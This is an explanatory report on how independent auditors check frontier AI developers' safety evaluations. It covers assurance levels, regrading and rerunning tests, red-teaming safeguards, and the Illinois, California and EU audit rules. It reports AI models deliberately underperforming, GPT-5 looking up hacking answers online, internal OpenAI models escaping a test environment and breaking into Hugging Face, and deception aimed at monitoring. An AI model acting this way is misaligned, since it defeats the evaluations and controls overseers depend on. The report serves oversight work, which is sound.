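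Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work 12 times faster. The other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. The project now takes 50 + 50/12, or about 54 days, so it moves only about 1.8 times as fast. A 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true, although the polls alone would not establish either.

METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the following 12 months, and found no evidence of significant ones. But thezvi quotes METR's warning that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in the result. If METR had stopped after its first set of documents, it might have published a different answer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most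 informative, so outsiders cannot easily check this finding.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public report, a private version and other unpublished data, then published a review. It judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

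The figure of 1.9 is not enough to prove this, because Anthropic had compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. Some of METR's evidence was also newer. The Indian Express reports that METR's data covered three recent unreleased models, and that Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and the last in September or October. The judgment about the August report therefore depends largely on private material, which METR could compare with the public text but other readers could not.

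Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions and that many of them matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

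## Deciding which evaluation results to accept, sample or redo

METR chose its questions and tests separately for each review. An auditor with dozens of evaluation results and a fixed budget needs a more systematic way to decide which results to accept, which to check in part and which to redo. The auditor also has to decide how deep the whole audit should go. Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels for that decision in January 2026.

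### The four AI Assurance Levels

At a higher AI Assurance Level (AAL), the auditor gets more time and access and takes fewer of the company's claims on trust. With black-box access, the auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the auditor see all of them. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels roughly as follows.

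| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some non-public information about it, and the company's written representations | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Gray-box access to the main systems, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and computing power, and interviews across departments | About $1 million or more |
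| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They are more specific about what an auditor could find at each level.

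| Level | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Careless safety work, favorable results picked from a larger set, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, and sophisticated fraud |
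| AAL-3 | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side assumes the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

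They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026, but that does not mean it is common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

### The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2

The extent to which auditors rely on the developer's word changes most between the two lowest levels. An AAL-1 auditor runs some private tests but largely takes the developer's statements at face value. If the developer reports that its model scored 40% on a test of hacking ability, the auditor may record that statement without checking how the developer got the number.

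At AAL-2, the auditor reproduces a sample of the developer's internal evaluations to check that the developer ran them as described. The auditor also looks for signs that the model deliberately underperformed, and confirms that the model under audit is the one the public uses. The auditor still uses company documents to decide where to look, but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has examined directly.

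Brundage and colleagues do not specify how many evaluations to reproduce, or which ones. Their AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas represent the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A faithful reproduction also doesn't show that the tests were hard enough or that the elicitation was thorough enough.

### Four questions about each result

The procedure below applies the accounting rules for specialists and internal auditors to the choice of which AI evaluation results to redo. No standard setter has adopted it. For each result, the auditor asks:

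- **How much does the conclusion depend on it?** The auditor supposes that the result is wrong and considers whether the audit's conclusion would change.
- **How much judgment did it take?** Counting computer chips takes little judgment. Deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon takes a lot.
- **Which answer does the developer prefer?** A result that saves the developer money or allows an earlier release needs more checking than one that causes it trouble.
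- **What would checking cost?** The cost includes money, time, scarce expertise and the danger of exposing sensitive material.

An auditor can choose a check based on its cost, but a doubtful result isn't more reliable because it's expensive to check. If the conclusion depends on a result that the auditor can't afford to check, the auditor has to narrow the conclusion or decline to give one.

The auditor then uses one or more of four kinds of check. A transcript is the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did during a test.

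| Check | What the auditor does | When it is suitable | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept with records | Compares the result with the records behind it and gets a written representation | An error would not change the conclusion, or repeating the work is impractical | False records, and activity that nobody recorded |
| Regrade transcripts | Scores the developer's original test runs again | The developer kept full transcripts and the grading could be wrong | Weak prompts, missing tools and omitted runs |
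| Rerun a sample | Has the model attempt some of the tasks again, or similar ones | The result is surprising or close to a limit | Small differences, and flaws that both runs share |
| Test independently | Designs and runs a different test | The result depends on the testers' skill or imagination | Anything the auditor's testers don't think of |

Developers' practice is partly consistent with this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors sometimes rerun a whole set of tests but more often concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

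### A hypothetical audit with four results

Suppose a developer concludes that its new model is safe to release, and offers four results in support.

| Result | Does the conclusion depend on it? | Judgment involved | What the developer prefers | Cost of redoing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training took three times as much computing power as for the previous model | Very little | Little | A low figure | Very high | Accept with records |
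| The model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer must add safeguards at 50% | Heavily | Some | A low score | Moderate | Regrade transcripts, then rerun a sample |
| A contractor's months-long trial found that the previous model gave novices no significant help with laboratory biology | Heavily | Much | No effect | Very high | Accept with records, and regrade a sample |
| The safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests | Heavily | Much | A high blocking rate | Moderate | Test independently |

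### The compute figure

The developer's policy requires a full set of safety tests if computing power has grown more than fourfold. The developer reports using 1.2 million chip-days for the new model (20,000 chips running for 60 days), three times the 400,000 reported for the old one, with the same type of chip. The auditor can recalculate the total from the job logs and compare it with the data center's bills.

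These records can contain errors that look plausible. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. HAL's software counted some model calls twice, so in 70 of 134 runs the reported model use was exactly double the true amount. HAL listed one 50-task run at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99, and either price is believable for that many tasks.

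If the developer's logs had missed half of the computing, the true growth would be sixfold instead of threefold, but the audit's conclusion would not change because the developer ran the full set of tests anyway. The auditor can therefore accept the figure after the record checks. If the developer had skipped the tests because growth was below fourfold, the figure would be critical and the auditor would need to test it much more.

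A full check is much harder, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about computing power on trust. Auditors also can't use the logs from one training run to detect another run that the developer never disclosed.

### Regrading the hacking benchmark

The hacking score needs more checking because it is only ten points below the limit and the developer prefers a low score. Regrading comes first because it takes little effort, and because rerunning the tasks with a faulty grader would repeat the fault.

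In one HAL test, for example, agents change flight bookings for a simulated customer, and the grader runs only when the conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped in a way that did not count as an ending, so the software graded only 51% of its runs and stored the rest as failures. Liu applied the test's grading rule to the stored runs without rerunning any agent. On the 41 tasks that involved the booking database, the general-purpose agent's average score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for that test.

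Some of the gain came from tasks an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. But in 23 of the ungraded runs, the agent made a change the task required and solved the task. A similar 13-point error would raise the hypothetical model's hacking score from 40% to 53%, above the limit.

Suppose the auditor regrades 30 of the 100 hacking transcripts at random and agrees with every grade. If eight of the 100 grades were wrong, a sample of 30 would still miss all eight about 5% of the time. If those eight were successes wrongly recorded as failures, the true score would be 48% rather than the reported 40%. With a much larger set of transcripts, a sample of 30 would miss an error rate of nearly 10% equally often.

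The auditor can learn more from the same effort by regrading only failures, because successes wrongly recorded as failures would hide a dangerous score. The model would reach the limit if ten of the 60 recorded failures were really successes. If five were, a random sample of 30 failures would miss all five less than 3% of the time. So if the auditor finds no errors in such a sample, the correctly graded score is unlikely to exceed 44%.

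Reading the transcripts can also reveal errors that regrading alone would not explain. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test runs. The review found refusals and faulty tools, both of which can lower a score without showing that the model lacks the ability. Other problems raise scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking task by looking up the answer online. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) paper reports that one agent's instructions contained examples from the test. The researchers discovered this from the agent's logs only after they had finished evaluating it.

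CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI reviewers with a list of known kinds of cheating. An auditor could do the same and have people check the suspicious cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates each flaw from 0 to 3, and gives a 3 only to clear flaws that change how often models pass. Such a scale helps auditors separate harmless irregularities from errors that affect the evaluation result.

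Regrading can introduce mistakes. When Liu ran a newer version of a grading program on stored tests from another benchmark, it misread the type of four files. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished and printed a result. It graded a similar file correctly. An auditor should try the grading program on a few transcripts with known results before using it on the rest.

The auditor also needs the raw logs. HAL's grading software added its own actions to the agent's list of actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution.

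### Rerunning some of the hacking tasks

Regrading can't show whether the model would score higher on another attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, software and settings, running each ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With only 100 tasks, the variation would be roughly twice as large.

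The number of attempts mattered even more. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt, on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A hacker who can try five times needs only one success, so the auditor has to find out which of these scores the developer's 50% limit refers to.

If the auditor runs the model on 50 fresh tasks of the same kind, the result will probably differ from 40% even if the developer did everything correctly. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is:

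√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

Chance alone produces a difference of more than about twice the standard error only 5% of the time, so the auditor's score would have to differ from the developer's by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Any score from about 23% to 57% would be compatible with the developer's report.

More tasks help less than one might expect, because the developer's own 100 tasks also contribute to the uncertainty.

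| Fresh tasks the auditor runs | Difference needed before chance is unlikely |
|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
| 200 | 12 points |
| 400 | 11 points |
| Unlimited | 10 points |

Even if the auditor's score doesn't clearly differ from the developer's, the model may still be above the limit. Suppose the model solves 24 of the 50 fresh tasks, or 48%. The eight-point difference from the developer's 40% could easily be due to chance. But if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, the combined score is 64 out of 150, or about 43%, plus or minus eight points, so the true score could be just above 50%. The auditor would have to run more tasks or report that it is unclear whether the model is below the limit.

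Rerunning the original tasks makes the comparison more sensitive, because each task is compared with itself and differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends paired tests of this kind. Suppose the auditor reruns all 100 tasks and 20 results change, 15 from failure to success and five from success to failure. The score rises by ten points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. With two different sets of 100 tasks, the difference would have to be 14 points to be about as unlikely.

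The original tasks are better than fresh ones for checking what the developer reported, but fresh tasks can reveal that the originals were unusually hard. Running a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for running many tasks, because the repeated runs don't cover any new tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating repeated runs of the same tasks as independent makes statistical tests unreliable.

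The auditor should also give the model a larger token budget in some of the runs, in case the developer's budget was too small.

### The biology trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial much like the hypothetical contractor's. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modeled the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models and the internet completed the main series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet (6.6%).

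An auditor would need a laboratory, more than 100 volunteers and several months to repeat such a trial, and the developer might release another model in that time. But the auditor can check much of the trial from records, as the FDA does with drug trials. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. The people who judged the results did not know the group assignments either. An auditor could compare the registered outcome and plan with the final report, and have a biologist regrade some of the participants' results from the laboratory records.

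An auditor could use the raw data to check how much the results depend on which participants are counted. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The preregistered main outcome still showed no benefit.

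An auditor could accept all these numbers and still reject a developer's claim that AI does not help novices. So few people finished the main tasks that the results are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion but were associated with a modest benefit.

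Another weakness of the hypothetical trial is that the contractor tested the previous model. The auditor could give the new model the questions that participants had asked the old one, and have biologists compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the new answers were clearly better, the trial would be weak evidence about the new model, even if the contractor had run it carefully. This comparison might take days instead of months, but it couldn't measure how well novices would use the answers.

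### The safeguard test

Suppose a developer's safeguards blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the auditor resent the same requests, the safeguards would probably block about 99% again. But a real attacker can write new requests, and needs only one method that works. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards which stop direct requests may fail against indirect ones.

The auditor should therefore hire people to attack the safeguards with their own methods. If one in 20 possible methods works, a team that tries 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. In practice, teams don't choose methods at random, so their skill matters more than the number of methods they try. A list of known weaknesses from the developer would save the team from rediscovering them. A failed attack would still be much weaker evidence about the safeguards than a successful one.

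Access can limit this work as much as money does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

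Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, which give outside evaluators staff-like access, as Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed. The developer would provide any further information the evaluators requested unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to tell them that reason.

### Links between results and missing evidence

The auditor should test the safeguards early because the outcome affects the other choices. Safeguards that hold offer some protection even if the model could help a novice with biology. If attackers get past the safeguards easily, the developer's case depends more on the claim that the model is not capable enough to do harm, so the auditor needs stronger evidence from the biology trial and the hacking test.

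A developer may also refuse to hand over transcripts or other records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor assume the worst unless the developer has an adequate reason, so that the developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result. But Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research points out on LessWrong that readers can't treat a poor rating given for missing evidence as a best estimate of the risk, and that the developer can dismiss it as uninformed. He recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little, and that some people at Google DeepMind found the rating less credible as a result.

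In the hypothetical audit, the auditor could avoid this problem by reporting that they could not confirm the score because of the missing transcripts. This differs from estimating that the score is above 50%.

### How much must outsiders test themselves?

Reviewers disagree about how much of the evidence outside auditors should produce themselves. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run their own tests at every level, to reproduce some of the developer's work at AAL-2 and above, and to choose their own methods instead of only validating the developer's.

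Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts, for example by running a test, from analyzing existing evidence. He counts METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports as analysis and its attack on Anthropic's monitoring as fact generation. He thinks the two may need very different skills and sees little reason for one organization to do both. He criticizes Brundage and colleagues, among others, for conflating them. He also suspects that in the period of greatest danger, outsiders should generate only "a pretty small subset" of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest.

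The two positions differ less than they first seem to. Brundage and colleagues let a lead auditor hire separate specialists, so the people who attack the safeguards need not also judge the whole case. Much of the direct evidence at AAL-2 is also company logs and documents, which the auditor examines but does not produce. In the hypothetical audit, the developer or its contractor produced most of the facts, and the auditor added one partial rerun and one independent test.

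They differ more over a company that might lie. An analyst who works only from the company's information can find contradictions in it, but can't detect a lie that is consistent with the rest. Brundage and colleagues designed their two highest levels to address this risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for the industry in August 2025, wanted outside assessments only "where appropriate", as a complement to developers' internal safety work rather than a replacement. Targeted confirmation might be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near one might also benefit from independent tests. This would save scarce expertise, but it is partly circular because the developer's own tests determine how far the model seems to be from the threshold. A test that badly underestimates how close the model is would also lead to a lighter check.

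The Forum also accepts that a reviewer who studies only a test's design can't catch mistakes made in running it. But it warns that full replication is expensive, that models vary from run to run, and that the developer may be unable to share some of the necessary technology securely.

Anthropic's chief executive, and later OpenAI's, committed to embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues report. OpenAI also backs a US bill that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, replies that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools to support them.

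The evidence so far supports both reading and testing, for different kinds of claims. Liu found four kinds of error from public files without running an agent, and METR got a developer to correct an answer by asking for details. But METR had to attack Anthropic's monitoring to find new weaknesses in it. We can't tell from these cases how often each method succeeds, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

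An experiment with planted errors could measure this. A developer could copy the files of some finished evaluations and add, say, 20 mistakes, including wrong grades, missing runs and weak prompts. One team would get only the files, and another could also run the model. If the first team found nearly as many of the mistakes at a much lower cost, that would support Shlegeris. If it missed most of the serious ones, that would strengthen the case for more outside testing. Some files would have to contain consistent but false records, because a team that only reads is most likely to miss those.

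The Forum's approach needs a different check. Outsiders could independently test a random sample of models that developers placed far below a danger threshold. If some turned out to be near or above it, it would be unsafe to let a developer's own result determine how closely anyone checks that result.

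## What AI audit laws require of the auditor's evidence

The question an audit law requires the auditor to answer affects which of the developer's results need checking. In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, and California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems. None of these laws specifies whether an auditor may accept a developer's own test results, or what the auditor must check first. That depends largely on whether the audit is about compliance or safety.

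### Auditing compliance and testing safety

The hypothetical developer's model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer must add safeguards if the score reaches 50%. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the test, compared the score with the limit and got the right person's approval before the release, as its own rules require. The developer's records are the natural evidence for this, because the question is what the developer did. In a safety audit, the auditor checks whether the model's true score is below 50%, and so tests the reported 40% by regrading transcripts or rerunning tasks.

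A developer can comply and still have an unsafe model. Suppose its safety framework, the document that sets out how it tests models and limits their risks, promises to give the model 10 million tokens per hacking task. If the developer gives it only 1 million, the auditor can find the breach in the logs without running the model. But if the framework doesn't mention a budget, the developer can use 1 million tokens and comply, even if the model would pass 50% of the tasks with more. A vague framework is easier to comply with and leaves the auditor less to check.

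### Who and what Illinois auditors examine

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law's audits with earlier laws in California, New York and the European Union, which generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

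The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors will have only a short record of compliance to examine.

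The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the section on frontier AI frameworks. The section also covers what developers publish about their models' risks. Checking some of its requirements involves the test results more directly than checking others.

| What Section 10 requires of the developer | Evidence the auditor could use | Whether the auditor needs to check the test results |
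|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework that covers ten subjects, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights | The framework | No |
| Follow the framework | Test plans, logs and release approvals | Only as far as the framework promises a certain quality of testing |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model | The full assessments | The auditor has to compare the summaries with the results, but not necessarily redo the tests |
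| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The evidence behind the statement | Often yes |

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a developer publishes that its model poses little such risk, an auditor can't tell whether the statement is misleading just by confirming that someone followed the procedure. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements the developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a faulty grading program turned a true score of 53% into 40%, and the developer had no reason to suspect it. The published score would be wrong, but the developer might not have broken the law. An auditor could therefore report compliance without discovering the error.

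The audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state, which is in a different section.

### What the Illinois auditor must conclude

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where applicable. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the requirements and given them enough authority. The auditor must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

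The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material" for this purpose. It also doesn't specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance, though that choice would greatly affect the evidence the auditor needs. One auditor might reproduce a sample of the developer's tests, as at AAL-2, while another reads the reports and interviews the staff who wrote them. Both could conclude that the developer had substantially complied, and a reader would have to compare the auditors' descriptions of their methods to see the difference.

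### Access and independence in Illinois

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits could make it hard for the auditor to regrade hundreds of transcripts or to show later what evidence supported a conclusion.

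The act doesn't mention access to the models themselves. An auditor who wants to rerun a test could argue that running the model is reasonably necessary. The developer could reply that records are enough for an audit of compliance. The auditor's argument would be stronger if the developer had promised a particular result in the framework, such as safeguards that block 99% of harmful requests.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the findings. The act doesn't expressly stop auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, although they must disclose conflicts of interest.

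A developer that fails to get an audit or to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

### What "generally accepted auditing standards" could mean

The provision of the Illinois act that comes closest to a rule on reliance requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act doesn't name any standards. In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) standards for auditing financial statements, which include rules on specialists and internal auditors similar to the IAASB's.

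If a court read the phrase that way, an Illinois auditor could use the developer's results, but only after evaluating the people who produced them and the data, methods and significant assumptions behind them.

A developer could argue for a looser reading because the AICPA's rules are for company accounts, the act concerns AI safety, and the legislature could have named the AICPA if it had meant those rules to apply. Under that reading, the best practices of AI auditors would matter more, and those are far from settled. The state would help auditors by publishing guidance before 2028.

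### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors, while California will register auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws, *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026), on September 9, 2026. CalMatters, a California news organization, publishes their texts.

Both laws concern "covered AI audits", which assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state laws such as SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify their claims.

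Legislators considered broader definitions. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of SB 813 that also covered assessments of a model against an "advanced safety standard". Another draft would have had the auditor assess whether a model met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final definition replaced that question with one about controls. An auditor can often answer a question about controls from the company's records, and may not need to find out how the model behaves.

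Starting January 1, 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in the state to first register with the Government Operations Agency. Several of the law's rules for registered auditors affect their use of other people's work.

| Rule in AB 1405 | What it means for an auditor of safety evaluations |
|---|---|
| Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including an assessment they materially designed or carried out for the company | A firm that ran a developer's biology trial can't later audit that trial |
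| Nobody may work on the audit who had a material role in its subject at the company in the previous 12 months | A developer's former head of testing has to wait a year |
| The report must describe material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access | An auditor who couldn't see the transcripts has to disclose this |
| Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years | An investigator can later see what the auditor accepted and why |

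The ban on evaluating one's own work clearly covers tests the auditor ran for a developer, but it is unclear whether advice such as METR's 17 recommendations to OpenAI amounts to materially designing a test.

The report must also cover the audit's scope, its results, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Unlike in Illinois, the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. A firm that did one audit for both states could face a conflict over records, since an Illinois developer may stop the auditor from keeping copies that California requires the auditor to retain.

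### Different standards for accountants and AI specialists

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". When they register, they must file a procedure that lists the standards they use and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. An auditor could include a policy on relying on others' results in that procedure, but the law doesn't require one.

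Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, including the AICPA's standards for attestation, which covers assurance on subjects other than financial statements. Those standards set conditions for using the work of specialists and internal auditors. A registered AI testing firm without accountants has no equivalent rules unless it adopts some. Accountants may therefore have the clearest rules on relying on others' work but be the auditors least able to rerun an AI evaluation themselves.

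### Independent verification organizations

SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and tell the state which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. An IVO's work is closer to safety testing than a covered audit is. But no developer has to hire an IVO, and SB 813 doesn't specify how much of a developer's testing an IVO should repeat.

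Developers may still want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

SB 813 requires the state to accept, as far as practicable, reports and audits prepared for similar requirements if they also satisfy the bill's own. A law firm, in a summary on Mondaq, describes this as a significant saving for organizations that have already paid for rigorous outside audits, though they would still have to check for gaps. The clause may be narrower than that, because it applies to the section on how auditors become IVOs. In either case, it concerns which documents the state will accept and does not give auditors general permission to rely on a developer's results.

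### The executive order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Set up the registry of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
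| Stop unregistered auditors from doing covered audits | January 1, 2029 | No change |

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. One idea was to place IVOs inside developers' offices for periodic audits and evaluations. Another was to have the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They go beyond audits of controls. The state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. An auditor would then need evidence about the model itself, and the developer's records alone would rarely be enough. These are proposals, and California's current laws don't require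 an audit.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce large-scale dangers, which the act calls systemic risks. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter covers testing the model, which the Illinois audit does not.

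Companies that sign this chapter agree to have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. The two main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early but could not find qualified independent evaluators.

The code therefore normally requires outside evaluation as well as the developer's own tests. But the outside evaluators' job is to produce more evidence, not to give an opinion on the developer's results. They might test the same model for the same danger without looking at the developer's transcripts. The code also lacks detailed rules, like the ones auditors have, on when evaluators may accept the developer's work.

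The first exception involves a different kind of reliance, because the company uses evidence about an older model to justify less outside testing of a new one. The hypothetical biology trial had the same weakness. If the company's comparison misses an important new ability, outside evaluators may not have a chance to find it.

### The FRONTIER Act

A U.S. federal law could eventually change what state auditors do. OpenAI was backing the proposed FRONTIER Act in September 2026 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Congress had not enacted it by early December, and if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to start again.

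Democrats will then control both houses, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects a strong standalone AI law to remain difficult to enact. Wiblin thinks such a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House.

Illinois's emergency management agency can let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. Requiring developers only to publish their test results would not be enough. The federal audits would have to cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, although Illinois's own audit leaves out incident reporting.

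### Whether AEF-1 fills the gap

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 for outside evaluations of AI. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Neither Illinois's act nor California's two laws mention it, though a California auditor could list it among the standards used in the audit.

AEF-1 could help an auditor decide whether to use a test by another outside firm, because the auditor would have better reason to trust the firm's objectivity if it met AEF-1's conditions. The auditor would still have to check the test itself.

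AEF-1 is less useful for the developer's internal evaluations, which are the main evidence in most of these audits. Its conditions for outside evaluators don't establish when an auditor may accept a developer's own score and when to check it further.

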